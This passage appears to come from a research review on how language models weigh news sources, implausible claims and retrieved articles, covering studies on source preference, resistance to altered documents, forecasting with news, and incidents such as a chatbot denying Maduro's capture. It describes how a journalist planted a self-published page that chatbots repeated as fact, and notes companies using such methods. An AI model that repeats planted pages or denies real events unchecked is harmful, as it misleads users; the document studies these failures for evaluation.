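| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Metales and colleagues criticize Gemini 2.5 Flash for being convinced by a single unverified report, which seems a little harsh. That someone was born in Lima is unlikely beforehand, as is any particular winning lottery number, but readers are usually right to believe an ordinary newspaper that reports it. The clearer fault is becoming more convinced by three copies of a report than by one, since the copies add no evidence. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 did this, and a note that the copies shared a source barely affected them.

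Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly to the note. Its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%, the rate for a single report, but it fell to zero. The model also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the same note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. A system that labels agency copy to help its users could therefore lead a model to reject accurate news.

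Forcing a choice between true and false exaggerates how readily some models believe a single report. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the single reports. Repetition still affected its answers when it had this option. It switched to "true" for 59% of the claims when shown three identical copies of a report, and for all of them when shown three differently worded reports.

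### Preferences among named outlets

A model can also draw on what it learned about real outlets in training. In their paper *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, had strong preferences and mostly agreed about which outlets were better, while the smallest models had weak preferences.

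A model asked about journalistic standards might reasonably consider the outlet, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. A second experiment was closer to what a news assistant does. For each of 3,855 events, the models received three real articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had to pick one. Most of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favor any source had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse.

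The models' choices between research papers depended on how well a source's reputation fitted the subject. They chose a paper labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. The subject made much less difference for news outlets, which Khan and colleagues suggest may be because newspapers cover everything. But a model that gives as much weight to a newspaper's reports on inventions as to its reports on elections would give the story about the water device too much weight.

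Models are also unreliable at recognizing outlets. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. The researchers also warn that models treat similar-looking names alike, which an impostor could exploit.

A model's strong preference for a source can outweigh the quality of what the source offers. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested 12 models on web searches for products, hotels and research papers. A separate model that couldn't see the sources judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then examined pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the searching model picked only one of them. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model picked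 the worse one 68% of the time. That figure was 19% when both sites were neutral and 2% when the better result came from the preferred site and the worse one from the avoided site. Relabeling the same item with a preferred site's name also made every model more likely to choose it.

Choosing a hotel differs from believing a report, and none of the sites were newspapers. But the experiment included GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are much more recent than the models in the other experiments. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger source preferences than older ones.

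### Reliable outlets and popular ones

A model's preference for certain outlets would be useful if it matched their record of accuracy. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether it does with 132 real news sites, using reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several sets of ratings. They chose equal numbers of reliable and unreliable sites at three levels of popularity to separate the effect of reliability from that of popularity.

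The researchers asked models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, they told it that a certain site gave a different figure and asked what it thought now. The site's figure was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and the multiplier did not depend on the site's reliability. The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials across 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and computed three main measures.

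- Source discernment is the correlation between how far the model moves its answer and how reliable the site is. It would be 1 if the model always moved further for a more reliable site, and it is 0 if reliability makes no difference.
- Truth discernment is the correlation between how far the model moves and how much closer to the truth the claim would bring it. Suppose the true figure is 40 and the model first answers 50, an error of 10. A claim of 40 would remove the error, an improvement of 10. A claim of 80 would raise the error to 40, an improvement of −30.
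- Correct defense is how often a model keeps a correct first answer when told a wrong one.

Source discernment was close to zero for every model, between 0.02 and 0.06. When two sites made the same claim on the same question, the models shifted more in response to the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time. Their shifts correlated slightly more with popularity (0.07 overall) than with reliability (0.03), though both correlations are tiny. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

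Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Simple credulity can produce a negative score, because a model that adopts every figure it is given changes its answer most in response to the most extreme ones, which also do the most harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this explanation, since it also had the lowest correct defense, at 53%, compared with a high of 92% for GPT-5.

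Larger and newer models did better on truth discernment and correct defense, but not on source discernment. According to the researchers, this is because better reasoning helps a model detect figures that conflict with facts it has learned, whereas judging a source requires information about that particular website, which training may not supply.

A model could fail at source discernment because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them accurately but doesn't use that judgment when answering. To separate these causes, the researchers had the models rate each site before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they were only partly accurate. The correlation between the ratings and how far the models changed their answers was 0.46, so the models also made only partial use of their ratings. Asking for the rating raised source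 discernment from about 0.03 to 0.09. A list of reliable outlets would fix only part of the problem, because a model can rate a site accurately and still not use that rating in its answer.

In 21.3% of all trials, models started with a wrong answer and moved toward the truth. In 22.1% they started wrong and moved further away, and in 20.1% they kept the same wrong answer. They kept a correct answer in 28.3% and abandoned one in 8.2%. These shares don't predict what would happen with real news, because four of the five multipliers make the claim false, and even poor news sites get far more than a fifth of their figures right. More generally, models made the best use of outside claims on the question sets where their own answers were already the most accurate. People add search to a model to fill gaps in its knowledge, but these models were worst at using outside claims where they had such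 gaps.

An outlet's name matters much more in the experiments of Khan and colleagues than it does here. This may be because their models saw rival outlets side by side, while these models saw one site at a time. A name could affect which of two articles a model chooses without affecting how far it believes a single article. Consistent with this, Metales and colleagues found that putting the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News on three differently worded reports made no model more likely to accept them. If this explanation is right, a search assistant's source preferences mainly affect which articles it picks, and once it has picked one, the outlet's reputation has little effect on whether it repeats the claim.

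### Resistance to implausible claims

A model that judges sources poorly could still handle the sealed power box correctly, as long as it resists claims more strongly the more they conflict with what it knows. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran the first large test of this in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, each with a document that contained the answer, and then altered that answer. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and made changes to names that ranged from slight (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to comical (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface).

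The table shows what six models did when they had answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong. The last column covers the opposite case, where the model had been wrong and the document was right. The first two columns don't add up to 100% because the models sometimes gave a third answer.

| Model | Switched to the false answer | Kept its correct answer | Accepted a correct document |
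|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones about twice as often as Claude did. So a model can accept corrections without being credulous.

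The models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from their own. For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 milligrams, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20. GPT-4o answered 45 when the document gave 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave 300. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer, though this effect was smaller than one might hope. For every additional 10 percentage points of probability a model assigned to its own answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

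But an answer can be far from the one on record without being implausible. One example from Wu and colleagues gives the Olympic record for men's 10,000-meter speed skating as 49.45, which the altered versions treat as seconds. A skater would have to average about 200 meters per second to match it. GPT-4o gave the same impossible figure without a document. When the document gave a time ten times as long, a little over eight minutes, GPT-4o accepted it, and Wu and colleagues counted this as adopting an extreme falsehood. The real record is about twelve and a half minutes, so the supposed falsehood was much closer to the truth than the reference answer. This is only one example, but dividing the distance by the time would have exposed the error, and measuring how far an answer is from the reference can't replace that check.

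*Task Matters* varied plausibility more directly. It first identified questions that a model consistently answered the same way, then gave the model a passage that supported the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One question is about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model answers that a rolling boulder made them, the plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the absurd one attributes them to a dance party that a witch held for tiny aliens.

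In one task, GPT-5.2 had to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89.2% of the time with a supporting passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. Absurd passages misled the model much less than plausible ones, but its accuracy with them was still 17 points lower than with supporting passages. The 33.7% score is a less clear failure than it looks, because the plausible contradictions came from real documents on questions with more than one acceptable answer.

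Another task gave the model both a supporting and a contradicting passage, and full marks required presenting both answers as possible. All six models scored higher when the contradiction was absurd. Those higher scores aren't obviously good, because the models earned marks for reporting the witch's party as one of two views, and a model that dismissed the party would have scored worse. A news assistant that behaved this way would tell its users that opinions differ on whether the sealed box works.

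The absurd passages in these experiments were also easy to recognize as absurd. An impossible claim in a sober, professional document is a harder case, and the closest test of it comes from medicine. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. It then asked nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the treatment had raised or lowered some outcome, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer.

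Without the trial reports, the models were more often uncertain about the objects and poisons than about the real treatments. With the reports, most of this doubt disappeared, and the models answered much as they had for the real treatments. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, no model's use of "uncertain" rose by as much as 13 points on average. Neither model size nor training on medical texts made a clear difference.

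The models' written reasoning went wrong in several ways, though one model did object that cocaine has no place in a treatment for HIV. Another decided that "SIM card" might refer to a flat material that the body could absorb. A third calculated the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group without comment. The SIM card case is the most worrying for news, because the model noticed the problem and then invented an interpretation that removed it.

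Mo and colleagues may make the models look more gullible than they are. The questions begin with phrases like "given these studies", so the user could reasonably be asking what the studies found. A model that reports the bowling ball's results may be summarizing the document rather than endorsing it. Some of the poisons are also less absurd than they sound, since British doctors prescribe heroin for severe pain under the name diamorphine. Still, most users would want to know that something was wrong with a trial of bowling balls, and the models rarely mentioned it.

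*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) suggests that we can't get a structural prior from a language model by checking how probable it finds a sentence that describes the event. The study compared sentences about impossible events with sentences about merely unlikely ones. In one comparison, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and the smaller models often did better than the larger ones. Earlier work had found that models give an impossible sentence a higher probability if its words suit the topic, as "brake" suits a sentence about a car. An article about an impossible machine is full of such words. A model's probability for a sentence measures how likely someone is to write it, and people write about perpetual motion fairly often.

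Resisting implausible claims is only useful if the model still accepts surprising claims that are true. In the experiment with copies, Metales and colleagues included claims that contradicted facts the models knew, some false and some legitimate updates. After three differently worded reports, Phi-4 accepted 25% of the falsehoods and 28% of the updates, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51% and 53%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31% and 41%. The models' knowledge made them harder to convince, but almost as much for true claims as for false ones. A model like this might reject the news of the prime minister's arrest for the same reason it rejects the story about the water device.

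### A credible outlet against a physical limit

None of these experiments tests a credible outlet's report against a limit that the model could work out for itself. Schuster and colleagues deliberately used equally plausible facts, so their ranking of sources doesn't show whether a model would still follow a government agency that reported something impossible. They acknowledge this limitation, giving moon landing conspiracy theories as an example. Ashkinaze and colleagues used real outlets, but physics doesn't rule out a wrong survey result. Some of their claims may have been arithmetically impossible, since tripling a share of 50% gives 150%, and it would be interesting to see separate results for those. *ClashEval* and *Task Matters* varied the claim but not the source's reputation. The medical trials came in a credible format, but a model can't rule out their claims by calculation, even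 the claim that a bowling ball helps patients.

The school arithmetic in Li and colleagues' experiment is the closest case to a derivable limit, since a model can refute a wrong answer by doing the sum. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the researchers estimated how much its own knowledge influenced its answers, compared with users and documents. On arithmetic, the model's own share was 26% when it had to answer immediately and 57% when it could reason first. On common-sense questions, where there is less to calculate, reasoning raised the share only from 31% to 34%. This suggests that a model is less easily swayed when it works out the answer before settling on one, although these results cover one model, and the assertions came from an unnamed user or document rather than a respected newspaper.

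Nearly all the tested models are old. *ClashEval* used models from 2024, and Schuster, Li and Khan and their colleagues mostly used small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in Ashkinaze's experiment was GPT-5, from August 2025, and the newest in *Task Matters* was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Current models would probably be much better at noticing that a claim breaks a physical law, so the rates of false adoption in these studies are best read as results for older models.

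There is less reason to expect source judgment to have improved as much. It didn't improve with model size or newer releases in the matched comparisons by Ashkinaze's group, and Song and colleagues found strong source preferences in models from 2026. A current model may therefore reject the sealed power box on physical grounds, yet still weigh poorly how much more to trust a report of an arrest from a careful newspaper than from a popular but careless one. Physics can't help it assess the arrest report, so it has to rely on source judgment, the skill these experiments found weakest. Extra instructions and training can reduce some of these faults.

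## Errors in both directions when models read live news

In most laboratory experiments, researchers give the model its documents. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news must first decide whether to search, then work with whatever the search tool finds. In early 2026, chatbots made public errors at both steps.

### A capture that ChatGPT denied

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in an early-morning raid and took him to the United States to face criminal charges (Fortune, 2026). Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT told him, "That didn't happen." It then blamed the claim on sensational headlines, social media, and people who confuse sanctions with military action, as Marcus (2026) recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, an AI search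 engine, also denied the raid and suggested that Barrett had seen misinformation. Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake.

*Wired* called the denials expected behavior, because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. That explains why the model didn't know about the raid, but not why the system didn't look it up. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a partner of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The model's training data was probably just as out of date on January 5, and ChatGPT answered correctly because it searched.

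One question asked on two days is weak evidence, and far more coverage was available by January 5. But major news organizations had already reported the capture when Barrett asked. Marcus got a correct answer just a couple of hours later and suspected that OpenAI's staff had patched the problem by hand. Even if he is right, OpenAI fixed the problem without waiting for a new model.

Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so companies use unpublished automatic rules to decide which questions need it. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud", which according to CJR meant that it spent less computation on the answer. If the question was flagged because it sounded far-fetched, the system was reducing computation on the kind of question where a search is most valuable.

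The raid's improbability did not justify denying it. The raid broke no physical limit, and it had a precedent, since American forces had invaded Panama in December 1989 and flown its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida for trial. It also followed months of growing American pressure on Venezuela, according to The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026). Training data that ended in September 2024 didn't cover those months, so a model trained on it had a prior that was outdated as well as low. The missing record of the raid had a likelihood ratio of 1, as did the missing record of the prime minister's arrest.

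Perplexity's answer claimed that no credible reporting supported the story. That describes the result of a search, and good reports were available. CJR grants that the answer was technically accurate because it called Maduro president "as of late 2025". This seems too generous, since the same answer flatly denied the invasion. Without a search, either system could have said when its training data ended and that it hadn't checked the news.

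Some doubt was justified that day because AI-generated pictures of the arrest were circulating. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) documents them. A chatbot should have rejected those pictures without taking them as evidence that the arrest hadn't happened.

### A contest that never took place

An example of the opposite error, accepting a false claim, came to light in February. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a post for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its search results) were repeating this as fact within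 a day, and only Claude was not.

A journalist could eat a lot of hot dogs, so physical reasoning couldn't rule out the claim and the systems had to evaluate its source. The source was poor because Germain was announcing his own victory. A real championship would also have left evidence elsewhere, such as photographs or accounts from other contestants.

The trick was easier because the contest was obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone searches for it, so a single page could dominate the results. A false page about an unknown contest also doesn't have to compete with accurate pages, as one about a real event would, because nobody writes corrections about it.

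Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to take the title with her own post about a later contest, and failed. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says he thinks his claim held up because other pages repeated it, including the BBC article in which he admitted it was false. If so, the systems treated a debunking as support, which is worse than counting a copy as confirmation. During the interview, the host searched for another of his inventions, traffic police who excel at Hula-Hooping, and Google's summary gave her the names and cities of two officers who don't exist.

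Germain also found companies using such methods to promote medical products and financial services. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, though Google calls this a clarification of existing rules, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Filtering out manipulative pages will help, but some will always get through. A decent answer to the hot dog question would have been that the only source is Germain's own post, which ranks Germain first.

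Searching more often would have prevented the Maduro error, but it also brings in more pages like Germain's. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, they went from declining 31% of questions to declining none as they began to search the live web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

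If all the other answers corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%. On balance, the 31 percentage points of refusals became 17 points of repeated falsehoods and 14 points of corrections. The test contains only false claims, so this apparently bad result leaves out the true stories that a searching chatbot can confirm.

### Forecasts with and without the news

Forecasting questions can reveal both errors, because a model can answer the same question with and without news, and both answers can then be checked against the outcome. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) selected 150 yes-or-no questions, 25 in each of six categories, from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question from model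 knowledge alone, then again with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created.

The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and for GPT-5 alone.

| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
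| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| All | 64% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

News helped models in finance and sports but hurt them in technology and entertainment. This may be because a recent share price or injury is a fact that bears directly on the outcome, while much of the coverage before a product launch or film release is rumor and promotion.

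Each category has 25 questions, so one question is worth 4 percentage points of a model's score. GPT-5's improvement in finance is one question, and the largest change, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 68% to 40% in entertainment, is seven. Averaging over the four models reduces the noise less than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions. Still, GPT-5, the newest of the four, didn't get worse in any category, so the harm may have been mostly a weakness of older models.

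The study also scored the models' stated probabilities, but those scores are hard to trust. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet the average squared error of its probabilities was 0.40. If each probability had been on the same side of 50% as the model's answer, the error would have been at most 0.34. The scoring may have treated some models' confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

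### Tariffs above 150%

One question, dated April 11, 2025, was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model put the chance at 12%. Its reasoning was that large tariff increases usually need consultations and legal steps and invite retaliation, and that eleven weeks was very little time. This argument relied on how institutions usually act, and the answer turned out to be no.

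Karkar and Chopra write that the model switched its answer to yes, with 65% confidence, after reading headlines from late April and May about a likely rise to 150%. They call this "rumour overweighting", meaning that the model let a report of what might happen override a sound view of how slowly policy moves. But in the log in their appendix, the model's probability rose only to 42% and its answer stayed no. The headlines they mention also shouldn't have been in the prompt, since the study was supposed to exclude anything published after April 11.

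The warning about rumors is sensible, because a headline calling a tariff "likely" doesn't put it into force, but the model's updates in the log mostly look reasonable. The snippets included reports that the rate had already reached 145%, so the argument about slow procedures had just failed, and a further increase of a little over five points would have been enough. The model did mention a remaining institutional reason for doubt, which is that a government that has just raised a tariff this far may wait to see what happens. In May the two countries agreed to lower their tariffs instead. The 42% estimate may have been somewhat high, but we can't tell from one outcome.

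The stock market example is a clearer mistake. On June 11, the question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. The model's probability rose from 34% to 54% after it read that the index had climbed back to 6,000 and that strategists had raised their year-end targets to 6,050. Year-end targets are almost no evidence about where the index will be in two days. It needed to gain 0.8% from 6,000 in two trading days, which would happen roughly a quarter of the time if it typically moves about 1% a day.

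In a third example, the news changed how the model interpreted a question about whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be a research program that usually opens applications then, and correctly answered yes. With news, it answered no, after seeing search results that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

### How far models revise a forecast

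Counting right and wrong answers doesn't show whether a model revised its forecast by the right amount. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) measures this with EvolveCast, a test that compares models' forecasts with the combined forecasts of people on the website Metaculus. The test matches 203 questions with news items, making 1,613 pairs. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, first gave a forecast as of the question's date, then another as of the news item's date with the news in the prompt.

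The researchers classified each forecast change as up, down or no real change. The best model matched the direction of the human forecasters' change 35% of the time, about the same as random guessing among the three. The models generally changed their forecasts too little, and their forecasts were further from the human ones after the news than before it. Giving them the whole sequence of news items instead of only the latest one didn't help, and it lowered the two larger reasoning models' scores from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%.

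The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, and the best score was nearly 49%. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be turning a judgment into a number.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human forecasters could read whole articles and anything else that came out that week, while the models got little more than a headline, so some of the models' caution may have been appropriate. The models also gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show changes of less than about ten percentage points. A second measure, based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, avoided this problem and gave similar results. All six models are far weaker than the ones that now read the news for people, so the result is mainly a reason to run the test on current models.

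Both studies are compatible with models that don't distinguish well between strong and weak evidence, although they seem to disagree about whether models make too much or too little of the news. Such a model will update too much on an analyst's target and too little on an official announcement, so telling it to trust the news more would fix only the second problem.

### Six chatbots on the day's BBC news

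In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web. Over two weeks in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 questions in six languages from each day's BBC stories, each with five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average on a sample of questions asked without the answer options. The BBC is easier to find online than most news outlets, although some AI companies don't use its pages.

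On the questions from the United States and Canada, accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. A chatbot that skips the search, as ChatGPT apparently did in the Maduro case, can therefore still pick the right option more than half the time, which makes the failure harder to notice.

The researchers used three language models to classify the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the search had found nothing useful, and in 33% it had found a related source with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

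In 123 answers, the chatbot put its own reasoning or earlier beliefs ahead of the evidence it found. These made up 8% of the wrong answers and about 1% of all 12,600 answers. Some may not have been real mistakes. For example, a BBC story gave a border's length as 2,500 miles, and the more exact answer of 4,096 kilometers was marked wrong. Only 23 wrong answers came from dropping a qualifier, as in the tariff example from Karkar and Chopra, where something proposed was treated as if it had happened. But these questions were about ordinary news, and chatbots probably override the evidence more often when a story is startling.

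Suzgun and colleagues also tested four of the chatbots on questions with a false detail. For example, a BBC story cited the Center for Progressive Reform as saying that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. These questions had a sixth option, that there wasn't enough information to answer.

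| Chatbot | Normal questions answered correctly | Altered questions answered correctly | False details noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

The first column covers all six languages and the other two cover only English, so the size of the drop is approximate. The scoring is also rather strict. The answer "53%, but the figure comes from the Center for Progressive Reform" would help someone who had confused the two organizations, but it can't earn credit on a multiple-choice test. This may partly explain why Claude noticed 78% of the false details yet got fewer than half the questions right.

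GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false details, which is a bad result under any scoring method. A month earlier, ChatGPT had rejected a true premise about Maduro. Plausibility probably explains both errors, because the false details were plausible and the raid was not. A general habit of doubting users can't explain the denial, given how many false details GPT-5 accepted. Plausibility is a reasonable starting point, but in both cases the system needed to check the claim against the day's reports.

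### Later tests

Results from 2026 are mixed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January, 11 leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. That is down from 35% the previous August, but the test used only ten claims. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections.

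The most encouraging result, from August, is in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In an experiment with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign governments. The AI summaries in search results did less well, but they also pushed back more often than not.

Models still repeat propaganda in some cases. Asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te, DeepSeek cited a Russian state outlet for the claim that more than a third of the population had. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot gave a similar answer, citing a fake news site whose headline put the number at 8 million. Source ratings would have helped, and so would comparing the claim with election results. Lai won the 2024 election with about 5.6 million of 14 million votes, so it is hard to believe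 that 8 million Taiwanese signed a petition against him.

Since February 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact has tested ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models on claims before anyone has published a correction. Its staff ask each model a neutral question about the claim shortly before publishing their own article. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. In most of them, a model accepted a false claim. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. But Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and did so again after the fact-check was published. Grok corrected one mistake about Zohran Mamdani when Full Fact's article appeared, then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

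Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI objected that the testers had used its developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. These objections are fair for what most users see, but other companies build products on the developer versions.

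Only about four of the 39 errors were denials of something true. Denials may be more common than this suggests, because fact-checkers mostly look into claims that turn out to be false. NewsGuard's tests have the same limitation. None of these tests measures how often a current chatbot would deny a real but startling event in the first few hours after it happens, as ChatGPT did in January.

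## Instructing and training a model to resolve the conflict

A developer who wants a news assistant to handle startling reports better can add instructions to its prompt or train the model further. Instructions are quicker and cheaper, so developers usually try them first. But an instruction that sounds sensible can make a model much easier to mislead.

### An instruction to verify that backfired

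A developer can tell a model to verify each article before relying on it. Lai and Huang tested this kind of instruction on 3,629 questions about news events. Of these, 1,827 are about events from January 2020 to April 2024, which the five models tested on them could have learned about in training. The other 1,802 are about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the training cutoffs of all six models in the study.

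The basic prompt told the model that the passage might be wrong and that it should give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted it. The Verify prompt told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, to abstain if it wasn't, and otherwise to base its answer mainly on the passage. It still allowed the model to use its own knowledge to catch obvious contradictions. The table shows how often each model adopted the planted answer from a false passage.

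| Model | Older events, basic prompt | Older events, Verify | Later events, basic prompt | Later events, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

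On the older events, the Verify prompt made every model adopt false answers more often, usually in place of correct ones. When asked whom Joe Biden had chosen in December 2020 to lead the US health department, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the basic prompt but repeated the passage's false answer, Julian Castro, under the Verify prompt. GPT-5.1 newly adopted 599 false answers, 552 of which replaced correct ones.

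The Verify prompt also made the models worse at using true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy with them fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. On 186 questions, it both adopted the false passage and declined to answer from the true one.

The prompt did this because it contains two separate instructions, one to check the article and another on which source to follow when they disagree. A well-written false article is relevant, complete and consistent, so it passes the checks that the prompt lists. Only the model's own knowledge could expose it, but the prompt ranks that knowledge below the article.

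To separate the two instructions, Lai and Huang ran a third prompt on the 902 most recent questions. It told the model to prefer the passage in a conflict but didn't ask for a check. Compared with the basic prompt, this raised false adoption in all five models tested. Switching to Verify, which adds the check, lowered it again in all five. For o4-mini, the rate was 82.3% with the basic prompt, 97.3% with passage priority alone and 95.6% with Verify. For Llama 4 Maverick, it was 90.7%, 96.7% and 79.2%. The check therefore helped on these questions, fully offsetting the harm from the priority rule in four of the five models but only a small part of it in o4-mini. The prompts also differ in other wording, such as when to abstain, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the check.

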